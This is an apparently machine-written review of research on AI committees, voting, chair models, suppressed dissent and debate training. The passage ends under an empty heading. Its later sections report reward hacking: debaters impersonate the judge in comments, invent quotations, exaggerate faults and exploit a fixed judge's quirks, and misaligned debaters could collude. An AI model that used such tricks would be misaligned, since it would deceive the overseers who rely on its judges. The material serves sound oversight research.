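On the trivia task, the personas seem to have helped the model recall facts it already knew. For a question about the singer Jay Chou's second album, the model created a "Jay Chou Fan" persona and gave the right song in that role. On the logic puzzles, the personas scored 10.6 points higher than a plain prompt, but step-by-step reasoning alone accounted for 8.1 of those points. Wang and colleagues did not compare the personas with a vote among several answers, a comparison that later became the harder test for such schemes.

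A committee made of copies of one model gives each role its own model call, so members can form a view before they read anyone else's. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) built a medical committee this way in *AI Consilium*. One model writes a separate opinion for each clinical role a case needs, and a joint discussion then combines and revises these opinions over several rounds. On published diagnostic cases, a model judge calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the joint reports higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. But the joint reports took more calls, so the higher scores do not show that the discussion itself helped.

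A council is a committee of different models. A well-known example is LLM Council, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published and called "a simple, local web app" (Language Log, *LLM Council*). According to VentureBeat, it works in three stages. Four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI answer the question separately, each reviews the others' answers without seeing who wrote them, and a "chairman" model writes the final response. This takes nine calls with the default settings.

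ReConcile, a method from 2023, also combines different models but has no chair. The models refine their answers until they agree, and the method weights each answer by the model's confidence in it (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, *Voting or Consensus?*, 2025). Other committees differ mainly in speaking order, which can be fixed, random or based on confidence.

### Whether personas make members different

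Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) provide the clearest evidence on committee membership in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room, where messages averaged seven words. The models spoke in random order until they agreed on an answer or reached ten rounds.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked mixed groups of three models to estimate from a photograph how many plastic disks a jar held. The average of a group's first estimates had a squared error of 0.195 (on a logarithmic scale), and the estimate the group agreed on after discussion had an error of 0.164. Groups improved less when the models saw one another's numbers but did not talk. Mixed groups also improved when they reviewed conference papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work and forecast football results.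 The researchers repeated the jar and paper-review tasks with groups of three copies of one model, which gained nothing from discussion.

Assigning a persona changes only a model's instructions. Bokov and colleagues cite studies in which a role label alone did not reliably improve performance and sometimes made answers depend on irrelevant details of the persona. They also point out that most medical agents are specialists only by prompt, and that nobody has trained or tested them in the specialty.

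In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), models playing the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men* reproduced the characters, the evidence and the lone dissenter, but not the gradual changes of mind. The underlying model also mattered, since a set-up that produces useful disagreement with Llama may produce monologues with GPT-4o. A persona can change how an agent talks and what it brings up. But a vote needs members who make mistakes on different questions, and the evidence that personas achieve this is thin and mostly indirect.

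### How shared errors limit a vote

For example, suppose each member is right 80% of the time. On some share of the questions, all members give the same answer, as if one had answered for everyone, and on the rest they judge independently. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote.

| Members | Always independent | Same answer on 30% of questions | Same answer on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
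| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 93.2% | 87.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 94.0% | 88.0% |

The last column combines the two kinds of question. With eleven members, accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 98.8% = 87.5%. Going from three members to eleven adds 9 points if the members are independent, but less than 4 if they share an answer on 60% of the questions, in which case accuracy cannot exceed 88% however many members are added.

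*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a committee is equivalent to. If every pair of votes has a correlation of γ, the vote share of n members varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

Language models voting in a committee often make correlated judgements. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to misleading questions. They estimated the correlation between the judgements behind each pair of voters' votes, where 0 means independence and 1 means identical judgement. The average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. For repeated samples from a single model, the median was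 1.00, and a vote among three samples was hardly better than one sample.

Li and Hai also derive the error that remains however large the committee grows. It is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their underlying judgements and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the remaining error is 13.9%. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from one family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families. A designer therefore has to measure which models fail together rather than rely on choosing models from different companies.

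A committee can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their mistakes reinforced one another.

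The type of answer probably explains much of the difference between these results and the large gains from voting in arithmetic, where all the votes came from one model. When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong votes go to the same one. In open-ended problems, wrong answers can scatter over many values, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out. If 40% of the samples give the correct answer, 595, and the other 60% are spread over a dozen different numbers, 595 wins the vote.

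### Voting or agreeing

Kaesberg and colleagues tested seven decision rules while keeping everything else about the discussion the same. Three copies of Llama 3 8B with automatically generated expert personas discussed each question. Under the consensus rules, the discussion ended when enough agents agreed on one solution. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the solutions, divided 25 points among the solutions or approved as many as it liked.

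| Task | One agent, step by step | Voting rules, average | Consensus rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 53.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2% | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| Specialist science questions (GPQA) | 29.9% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
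| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5% | 54.8% | 28.4% |

The reading-comprehension figures are F1 scores, and the voting averages exclude approval voting. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points. They suggest that repeated checking catches factual errors, while voting allows several lines of reasoning.

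The advantage of voting in reasoning comes almost entirely from reading comprehension and the murder mysteries, since voting and consensus were level on StrategyQA. In reading comprehension, consensus did better when the passage did not contain an answer. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The majority rule (more than 50%) and the supermajority rule (more than 66%) differed by 3.5 points on StrategyQA, even though two agreeing agents out of three satisfy both.

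Consensus took fewer rounds than voting, averaging 1.42 compared with 3.38, mainly because voting could not start earlier. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussions before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it. Under approval voting, 59% of discussions ended without a decision because agents often approved every solution.

Earlier tests with MALLM, a software framework for running such discussions, produced a similar pattern. Consensus did best on knowledge tasks, while voting and a judge's decision did better than consensus on logic tasks. Changing the information agents had when deciding made little difference, but decisions improved when agents wrote their solutions independently. In the 2025 experiments, requiring every agent to draft an answer before discussion raised scores by up to 3.3%.

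Confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to members who report higher confidence. If two members choose A with 45% confidence each and one chooses B with 95%, A wins an ordinary vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 95 to 90. The weighting improves decisions only if confident members are right more often. This was true of people who judged a debate, but models in peer debate were overconfident whether or not they were right.

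Discussion can work better than voting when the members are checking someone else's work. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels of models on finding errors in individual steps of a solution, which people had labelled beforehand. For one panel, a moderated discussion reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and sound steps) of 84.5%, compared with 77.8% for a majority vote. The vote caught only 63.0% of the faulty steps because it missed many errors that only a minority noticed. The discussion caught 87.1% but raised more false alarms. Most of the gain in balanced accuracy did not require a discussion, since flagging every step that any member doubted reached 82.0%.

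### What a chair does with the members' work

A chair reads what the members wrote and produces the final answer. This can preserve more detail than a vote, but it also lets one model's habits determine the result. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as chairs by changing one feature of the material they received and keeping the rest fixed.

One test used real submissions to a machine-learning conference. The chair could read the whole paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three vague reviews opposed the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review supported it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 20% of cases with Claude Opus 5 and 71% with GLM-5.3, averaging 48% across the eight models. The conference's decisions were not always right, and a chair that read only the paper would also have disagreed with some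 of them. But the models sided with the vague majority 17 percentage points more often than their own reading of the paper would predict. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores barely changed this.

A second chair could overrule the first, but the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. When a prompt spelled out the chairs' duties, including the duty to override a recommendation based only on a vote count, they followed a majority with vague arguments 28% of the time instead of 48%. The same prompt also reduced how often they followed a majority with detailed arguments, from 99% to 91%.

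In another test, the chair of a parliamentary inquiry summarised evidence from witnesses who had each attached two limitations, such as a small sample, to their main claim. Depending on the model, the chair left out both limitations for 20% to 65% of the claims it cited. Chairs handled errors they could look up far better. When Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in a lawyer's argument, only 2.9% of the rulings repeated it as true. A chair's summary is therefore least dependable for reservations and minority arguments, which no one can check by looking up a simple fact.

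Some chairs discard the variety that a mixed committee is meant to supply. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes a mathematical task in which the chair repeatedly chose the same degenerate solution from GPT-4o, which had the highest score, and the alternative strategies disappeared from the output. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argues that a diverse team helps only if the step that combines its answers is good enough, and that a uniform team does better otherwise. This may explain why experiments on mixed teams have produced contradictory results.

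### How much disagreement to expect

Users may take a divided committee as a sign that something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that division is normal even when every member is competent and independent. They count a committee as visibly divided if at least two members are on each side. For K members who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible division is

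1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

The subtracted terms cover the cases in which all members, or all but one, agree. With five members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right in 68.3% of cases and the committee is visibly divided in 57.6%. Adding a sixth member and settling ties by coin toss leaves the majority right in 68.3% of cases, but the committee is now visibly divided in 72.6%. If each member is right 70% of the time, visible divisions are more common than correct majorities in committees of 14 or more.

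If each member is at least 80% accurate, near-unanimity never becomes less likely than a wrong majority, however large the committee. For K members with accuracy p, the chance of near-unanimity falls roughly in proportion to pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority in proportion to (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴷ. These rates are equal at p = 4/5. Below that, the chance of near-unanimity falls faster, so a wrong majority becomes the more likely outcome once the committee is large enough.

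The 80% figure does not mark the point at which dissent becomes useful or a committee becomes unreliable. Twenty members who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, but a user would still see a division in about 61%. Close votes deserve less trust. With 14 members at 70% accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. All of these figures assume that members err independently, and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence when they share errors.

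### How discussion removes disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured what happens to useful disagreement when panel members see one another's verdicts. Seven models from different providers first judged independently whether programs were correct. In this first round, the panel was right in 65.3% of its 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others, so a close vote was a useful sign that the panel might be wrong. Each model then read the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning.

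After one exchange, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the exchange, two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts had at least one dissenting vote. After three exchanges, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial software test. This corrected a few decisions before the discussion and none afterwards, because one vote can change the verdict only when the panel is split 4–3. The number of 4–3 splits fell from ten to two after the first exchange and to zero after the second.

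Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. Asking the judges to look again, with no information about their peers, produced 79.6% of the rise, and showing them their peers' verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5%. These two comparisons come from a matched set of 280 programs. The round-by-round figures cover the 291 of 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. Those 291 were easier than the rest, so the size of the effect on hard cases is less certain.

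Agents that join the majority do not always abandon their own view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined concepts read from models' internal activity and found that, in three of the four models tested, some agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied the same behaviour through agents' responses, asking each one separately for an answer that no other agent would see.

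Their mathematical model explains when a small correct minority can win over a group. Agents hide their disagreement with the majority at rate c, and those who hide it come to adopt the majority's answer at rate a. Open disagreement moves agents towards the truth at a net rate γ. The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, or equivalently if c is below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, this limit is about 55%. If agents hide 40% of their disagreements, (1 − c)γ is 0.36 and ca is 0.20, so the minority grows. If they hide 70%, the values are 0.18 and 0.35, so the minority dies out.

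Mansuri and colleagues studied hidden disagreement using tasks in which each agent held only some of the clues, so the group had to pool them. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less, and discussion then helped more. Models that reason before answering often stated their dissent but also adopted the majority's answer more readily, and turning their reasoning off made discussion more useful. Honesty instructions have limits, however. When the team forced four models to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini gained, because the other three were already giving those answers in public.

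It is safest to record dissent before the members read one another's answers, because a record written after the discussion, or by a chair alone, may leave out the disagreement that would have exposed a mistake. Saving each member's first vote, reasons and reservations requires no further model calls.

### Deliberative Collective Intelligence

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) presents Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), a four-member protocol that includes a record of dissent in its design. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer proposes possibilities, the Challenger looks for weak points and the Integrator combines the results. In the main experiments, all four were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different system messages.

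Members must label each contribution with one of 14 types of move, including "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence), "bridge" (connect two positions) and "update" (revise one's own view), and must state their tone and purpose. A program rejects contributions that do not fit the format and prompts the member to try again. A shared document records the current ideas, with a separate section for unresolved disagreements.

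A session begins with a joint statement of the problem, after which each member gives a first view without seeing the others'. The members then question and extend one another's ideas, and the program merges duplicate proposals into at most five options. The members challenge and revise these options, then score up to three finalists. A member's score counts in proportion to its confidence, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to the criterion.

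Suppose the Explorer gives option A 10 points and option B 5, while the Challenger gives them 5 and 8. A simple sum favours A by 15 to 13. Suppose instead that each member's scores are multiplied by its confidence and its evidence strength. If these are 0.6 and 0.5 for the Explorer, its scores have a weight of 0.3. If they are 0.9 and 0.8 for the Challenger, its scores have a weight of 0.72, and option B wins by 7.26 to 6.60. The members rate their own confidence, so an overconfident member's scores get too much weight.

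The session ends early if one option is clearly ahead, has enough support or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise the members get another round, up to a default maximum of two. If they still have not decided, the program applies tie-breaking rules, starting with pairwise comparisons between the finalists. As a last resort, the Integrator chooses between the top two. These rules ensure that every session ends with a decision, but not that the decision is good. The program used the tie-breaking rules in 51% of sessions.

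The output is a "decision packet" containing the chosen option and the reasons for it, the remaining objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasoning and confidence, the next steps, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

Prakash compared DCI with four simpler methods on 45 tasks. A stronger model scored the answers from 1 to 10 without being shown which method had produced them.

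| Method | All 45 tasks | Pooling partial information (5 tasks) | Software architecture (10 tasks) | Routine decisions (5 tasks) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.73 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four answers, judge picks one | 8.78 | 9.30 | 9.19 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| One model, several attempts | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.22 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.13 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
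| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 5.78 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

DCI used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and scored significantly lower, by 0.60 points. On the 40 non-routine tasks, it beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points (95% interval 0.41 to 1.54), but more than half of that lead came from the ten architecture tasks, where unstructured debate did unusually badly. DCI still scored below the single agent when the routine tasks were left out, with domain scores averaging 8.60 for DCI and 8.96 for the single agent.

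DCI beat the single agent only in the domain that required combining partial information, by 0.31 points on five tasks. On the five tasks chosen because reasonable experts would disagree, DCI scored 8.15, slightly below unstructured debate (8.24) and well below the single agent (8.87), even though preserved dissent should have helped most there.

DCI produced a decision packet in every session and a minority report in 98% of them, while the other methods produced no minority reports. This shows that the format works, but the other methods might also have been able to use it. Prakash does not mention asking them for a minority report. A single agent could write one on request, although no separate member would hold the view it reported. Without such a request, the single agent already listed more risks than DCI (10.5 per task against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8). These counts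 do not measure whether the records help an outside auditor.

Prakash also removed parts of the protocol one at a time on 25 tasks. The full protocol averaged 8.24, compared with 8.61 without the four roles, 8.32 without the typed moves and 8.33 without the closing procedure. None of these differences from the full protocol was significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that any one part improves the answers. Replacing two of the four Gemini members with GPT-4o gave a score of 8.71 on five architecture tasks, compared with 8.13 for the all-Gemini committee. This fits the other evidence for mixing models, but five tasks are too few to confirm that mixing helps. Prakash notes that members can drift out of their roles in longer sessions and that even the Challenger may soften its objections.

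### Choosing the best answer instead

If discussion adds so little, a committee could collect several answers and have a capable model choose one. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) report a result that favours this approach. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the three alternatives, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts, GPT-4o-mini scored them against a list of criteria, or an agent defended each draft in a structured debate before GPT-4o chose a winner.

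| Method | Model that chose the draft | Win rate | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | GPT-4o | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Debate | GPT-4o | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring by criteria | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6% | 8,346 |

Kaushal and Singh's judging method greatly limits what can be concluded from these win rates, because GPT-4o chose the baseline's answer and then also judged which method's answer was better. Suppose the five drafts are equally good but GPT-4o prefers the third. The baseline submits that draft, and any method that submits another one loses unless GPT-4o judges differently the second time. The baseline therefore has a large advantage unrelated to accuracy. The order of the other methods fits this explanation, since the debate, where GPT-4o also made the final choice, did better than the two methods that relied on GPT-4o-mini.

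It is also unclear what the percentages count. Kaushal and Singh describe comparing each protocol separately with the baseline, which should produce a baseline win rate for each comparison. But the four reported rates add up to about 100%, and the reported wins add up to 271 for 270 questions, so the figures look like shares of a single four-way contest. If so, 82.5% and 13.8% are the baseline's and debate's shares of that contest, not the result of a head-to-head comparison. Kaushal and Singh also do not explain how they counted cases in which two methods chose the same draft.

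A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of cases overall and in 78.1% of those the baseline had won. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to GPT-4o as a judge, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had also written one of the five drafts. All the protocols could only select a draft, so the experiment does not test committees that revise or combine answers.

In the study, GPT-4o as judge usually preferred the draft that GPT-4o had chosen directly to the outcome of a debate, and the direct choice used 40% as many tokens. This does not show that debate chose less accurate answers, because Kaushal and Singh reported no accuracy against the reference answers they had prepared for every question. Scoring each method's chosen draft against those references would remove the advantage the baseline gets from using the same model as selector and judge.

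## What training the debaters changes

The debates and committees described so far leave the models' weights unchanged. Training changes how the models argue, and what they learn depends on what the training rewards. A critic may learn to find real errors or to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and a peer may learn to recognise a sound argument or to follow the majority. These effects are hard to isolate because a model trained on debates about mathematics also gets extra practice at mathematics.

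### The training loop

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, one model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who critiques her solution. Each reasons privately before writing, and the judge sees only what they write. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour her, and Bob's is the remaining share.

The training program compares several versions of the same turn to decide what to reinforce. It picks a turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and has the model write that turn several times. Suppose it picks Bob's turn and gets three critiques of one solution. The judge reads each critique separately and gives Alice six, four and one of its eight votes. Bob's rewards are the remaining shares of the vote, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.875, so the update makes critiques like the third more probable. When the program picks Alice's turn, it compares several solutions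 to one problem, each with its own critique, and updates the same weights.

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first response and discard Bob. They therefore measure success by how often Alice is right, whereas earlier work on trained debaters measured the accuracy of the judge who read the debate. They accept that Bob may lie, and compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible.

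### Self-play on hidden stories

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about passages that the judge could not read. Each debater argued for one of two answers without seeing its opponent's argument, and a program marked which quotations came from the passage. The judge scored both answers, and each debater's reward was the score for its own answer minus the score for the other.

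Radhakrishnan trained both the debaters and the judge, using the correct answers to train the judge. The debaters became more convincing over 50 training steps, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures average over debaters from different stages of training, so the gain reflects the judge's improvement.

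*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the link that Radhakrishnan had looked for. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand on human verdicts and then left unchanged. The debaters, built on Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating. They then debated copies of themselves, writing two versions of each speech. A program continued the debate from each version and recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the debaters to favour the speeches that led to higher confidence.

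The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. Judges who read debates between two fully trained copies were 4 percentage points more accurate than judges who read debates between imitators. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make judges more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants quoted fewer, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the original judge with an untrained GPT-4o, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had probably learned to exploit quirks of the original judge.

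Rebuttal added little to judges' accuracy. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after reading a single consultant. One-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates. As with untrained debaters, much of the gain may come from evidence the judge could not otherwise see.

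### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment approximated training with best-of-N selection. The model writes N versions of a turn, and a program keeps the one that does best with the judge. The weights stay the same, but the selected versions suggest what training on the judge's verdicts would reinforce.

Suppose a judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B a 70% chance. Selecting by the judge's score alone would pick A. If the most damaging critique lowers A to 30% but B only to 60%, selecting with a critic would pick B. To estimate such scores, Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls and $500 per question.

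On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but give correct answers less often. Adding a critic corrected this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On puzzles with coloured grids, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, and debate raised it further. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal made results worse, and letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

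A critic that only followed its prompt raised the solver's accuracy about as much as one whose critiques were selected as the most damaging of ten, with no detectable difference between them. If actually training the critic also makes no difference, developers could train only the solver and leave the critic to a prompt.

Arcadia Alignment does not consider the matter settled. The main tests used only 28 questions, and strong selection made the estimates noisy. The critics had no private reasoning, so they often raised several unfounded objections before reaching a real flaw, which probably made the judge distrust them. Selection works on one question at a time, so it does not show whether a model would learn tricks that fool the judge on many questions.

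Critics do learn such tricks in real training. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics debates before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge hacking grew worse. The model could solve most of the problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from learning to work within that limit.

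### A solver and critic trained together

In experiments reported in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues chose problems that left the model room to improve. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

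In the baseline, Alice wrote solutions and the same judge voted on them, with no critic. Another run, meant to show the best result that could be expected, based Alice's reward on the true answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls | Declines steadily |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Holds steady | Stable for much longer |
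| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and the peak with true answers. The difference of 2 points is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures combine three baseline runs and four debate runs, but there was only one run with true answers.

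The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer needs known answers to find the peak, and this kind of training is meant for tasks that lack them. Without a critic, the developer would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model. Extra training does not explain debate's advantage, because it made the baseline less accurate.

To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct solutions approved and wrong solutions rejected, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong solutions approved and correct solutions rejected, the coefficient is

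(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. If Alice then learns to write more convincingly and the judge approves 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.29. The share of solutions approved rises from 75% to 94%, although still only 70 are correct. In the baseline, the sign of judge hacking was that the coefficient fell while the reward rose.

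### What Alice and Bob learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, Alice did not develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims. He also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won him a majority of votes.

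The reward shaped Bob's final behaviour more than his prompt did. One version of the prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end he behaved the same way under both prompts and rarely conceded. A prompt-only critic is not trained on a reward that could override its instructions.

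The same was true when Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win votes. They call this a fairly mild test and have not yet tried it on a model that learned to mislead during training.

### Weaker judges and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy then held up best when Alice could answer Bob's critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. A rebuttal gave no advantage with the ordinary judge.

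The debaters' arguments were often poor. When arguing to the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations, but the extra round still led the judge to look at the mathematics more closely.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested debate without training and found that it helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The two results are compatible if the weakened judge was still above that level.

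### Why judge hacking is the default

In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, while Alice's accuracy collapsed. The limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless such rules restrict the players.

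Bob's reward depends only on the judge's votes, so he gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. If Alice is right three times out of four, an honest Bob would have to concede most debates and would receive very little reward. Bob also has the advantage of going second, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, whereas she must write one that will withstand whatever he says. The judge favours longer text, and it cannot learn from its mistakes because its weights are frozen.

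Tricks for winning the judge's approval may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, learning from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while the ability to win approval declined less. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem.

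Bob also struggles to learn to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate test, Alice's model stayed fixed and Bob was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing her. He improved only slowly. When the reward instead depended on his own verdict, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Bob could evidently recognise errors, but the judge's votes may have been too hard to shift, or too noisy, for him to learn how to convince it.

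A 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors, and it doesn't prevent other ways of influencing the judge. Bob still used capital letters and called minor faults catastrophic. Two other remedies, neither of which used a critic, did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, and Alice learned to exploit it faster. In the other, Alice had to write in short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

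A better judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small solvers on grade-school mathematics without a critic, using 12 pairings of solver and judge. The judge was at least as large as the solver in 11 of them. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. In one pairing, the judge's approval of the solver's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled least. Wang could not establish whether the judge's ability or the gap between its ability and the solver's mattered more.

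Matching the rewards to a theory may not be enough to align the debaters' incentives either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was as useful as one whose critiques it had selected for their effect on the judge. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training Alice against a critic with frozen weights worked no better than training her without one, and concluded that Bob must train alongside her. This may be because Alice learns, over many updates, which errors a fixed critic misses. A single round of selection would be less likely to reveal this. The two groups also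 used different models, judges and tasks, and Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs.

Training both players delayed Alice's peak performance, because only about half of each batch of examples trained her to solve problems and the team had to make smaller updates to keep the training stable. The players also share weights, so learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve, but separate models would need twice the memory.

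Developers could also train a model by debate and then sometimes run the full debate while it is in use, to catch bad behaviour. Kenton and colleagues think this would be safer than relying on untrained debaters, because two models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They have not tested the idea, and all their results so far are on mathematics problems with definite answers. On tasks without definite answers, a judge may find it much harder to recognise a persuasive but wrong argument.

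### Earlier training for peer debate

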